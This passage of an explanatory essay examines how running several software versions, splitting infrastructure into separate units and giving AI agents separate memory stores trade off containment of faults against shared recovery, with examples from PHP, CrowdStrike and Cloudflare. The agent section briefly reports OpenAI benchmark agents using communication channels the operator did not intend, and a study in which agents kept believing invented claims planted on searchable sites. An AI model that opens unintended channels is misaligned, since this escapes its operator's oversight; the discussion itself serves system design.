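A staged release keeps deployments different only until it is complete. An operator can also run several versions permanently, so that a new mistake in one leaves the others working.

Suppose an operator divides its fleet equally among three versions, and each has a 1% chance of developing a fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, all three versions fail together about once in a million months, while a fleet on one version fails entirely about once in 100. However, some part of the divided fleet fails in about 3% of months. If a fifth of each version's faults come from something all three inherited, all three fail together about once in 500 months.

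The PHP flaws were inherited in this way. They had been in the language for more than a decade, and its maintainers had to fix versions 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5, so choosing a different supported version did not protect a website. AI models from different providers can have the same problem, since they often share errors. Staying a version behind on the sensor also didn't protect CrowdStrike's customers in 2024, because it gave them no control over the faulty file.

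Old versions can also be harder to repair. Deniz notes that PHP 8.1 and earlier were already out of support, and that the maintainers published only minimal source-code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. An operator that keeps an old AI model as a backup would also need to keep finding and repairing its weaknesses. None of these accounts compares failure rates between single-version and mixed-version fleets, so the benefit of mixing versions is still inferred from how faults arise.

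### Dividing infrastructure into separate units

Cloudflare has divided the system that runs its customers' programs into independent services for different groups of customers. It updates the service for free customers first and the most critical services more slowly. The company expects its software to detect and reverse a bad change before it affects more than a small percentage of free customers. As in the modular springtail networks, damage that starts in one unit should be less likely to reach the others.

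Separate units give little protection if they all receive the same faulty change at once, as Cloudflare's data centres did in both outages. They may also depend on the same supporting services. In the November outage, the bot-detection failure disabled Turnstile, a service that checks whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so customers who weren't already logged in often could not change their settings to work around the outage. Security controls and other failed systems also slowed the staff who were trying to repair the network.

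Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. These measures speed up recovery from a joint failure but, unlike splitting a system into separate units, do not make one less likely.

Separation also prevents units from helping one another. In the earlier example of a remote-help queue, workers could answer 600 requests an hour. With 500 arriving, the average delay was 36 seconds. Suppose the requests come equally from ten cities and the operator gives each city its own team. Each team can answer 60 requests an hour and receives 50. By the same formula, the average delay is 1/(60 − 50) hours, or six minutes, which is ten times as long.

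If requests from one city rise to 70 an hour, its own team falls steadily behind. A shared queue would receive 520 requests an hour in total and answer them with an average delay of 45 seconds. But if that city's requests rise to 200, the total is 650 and a shared queue falls behind for every city, while separate teams confine the problem to one. An operator could get some of both benefits by letting teams share work normally and separating them when one city's demand becomes extreme. That would work only if the operator noticed the surge in time and the mechanism for separating the teams didn't fail too.

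### Giving agents separate memory

Giving agents separate stores can keep a false entry from reaching all of them, but they may still pass it on in messages or find the same claim on an outside website. If only messages are limited, the entry can still spread through a shared store.

Agents may also find channels that the operator did not intend, as OpenAI's benchmark agents did in July 2026. So an operator that gives each agent a separate memory still has to check which files, tools and network services all the agents can write to.

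No published study appears to compare failure rates before and after an operator separated its agents' memories. The closest evidence is Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented claims, in which agents continued to treat a claim as true while articles promoting it remained searchable. This suggests that access to a shared store matters, but Yu and colleagues did not test the effect of dividing the store.

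Separate memories may slow down corrections as well as errors. Suppose that 100 agents share one store, and that each has a 5% chance per day of noticing a false entry and correcting it for everyone. Somebody notices within about a day on average, so the entry misleads the group for a total of about 100 agent-days. If the operator creates ten stores, each shared by ten agents, a false entry in one of them lasts about two and a half days on average, because fewer agents are checking it. But it misleads only ten agents, so the total is about 25 agent-days, a quarter of what it was with one store.

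The result reverses if the false entry comes from a website that all the agents read. Each of the ten stores then gets its own copy, and each group has to discover the mistake separately. The total rises to about 250 agent-days, two and a half times the total with the shared store. Separating the stores helps against an error that starts with one agent, but it can prolong one that reaches them all from outside.
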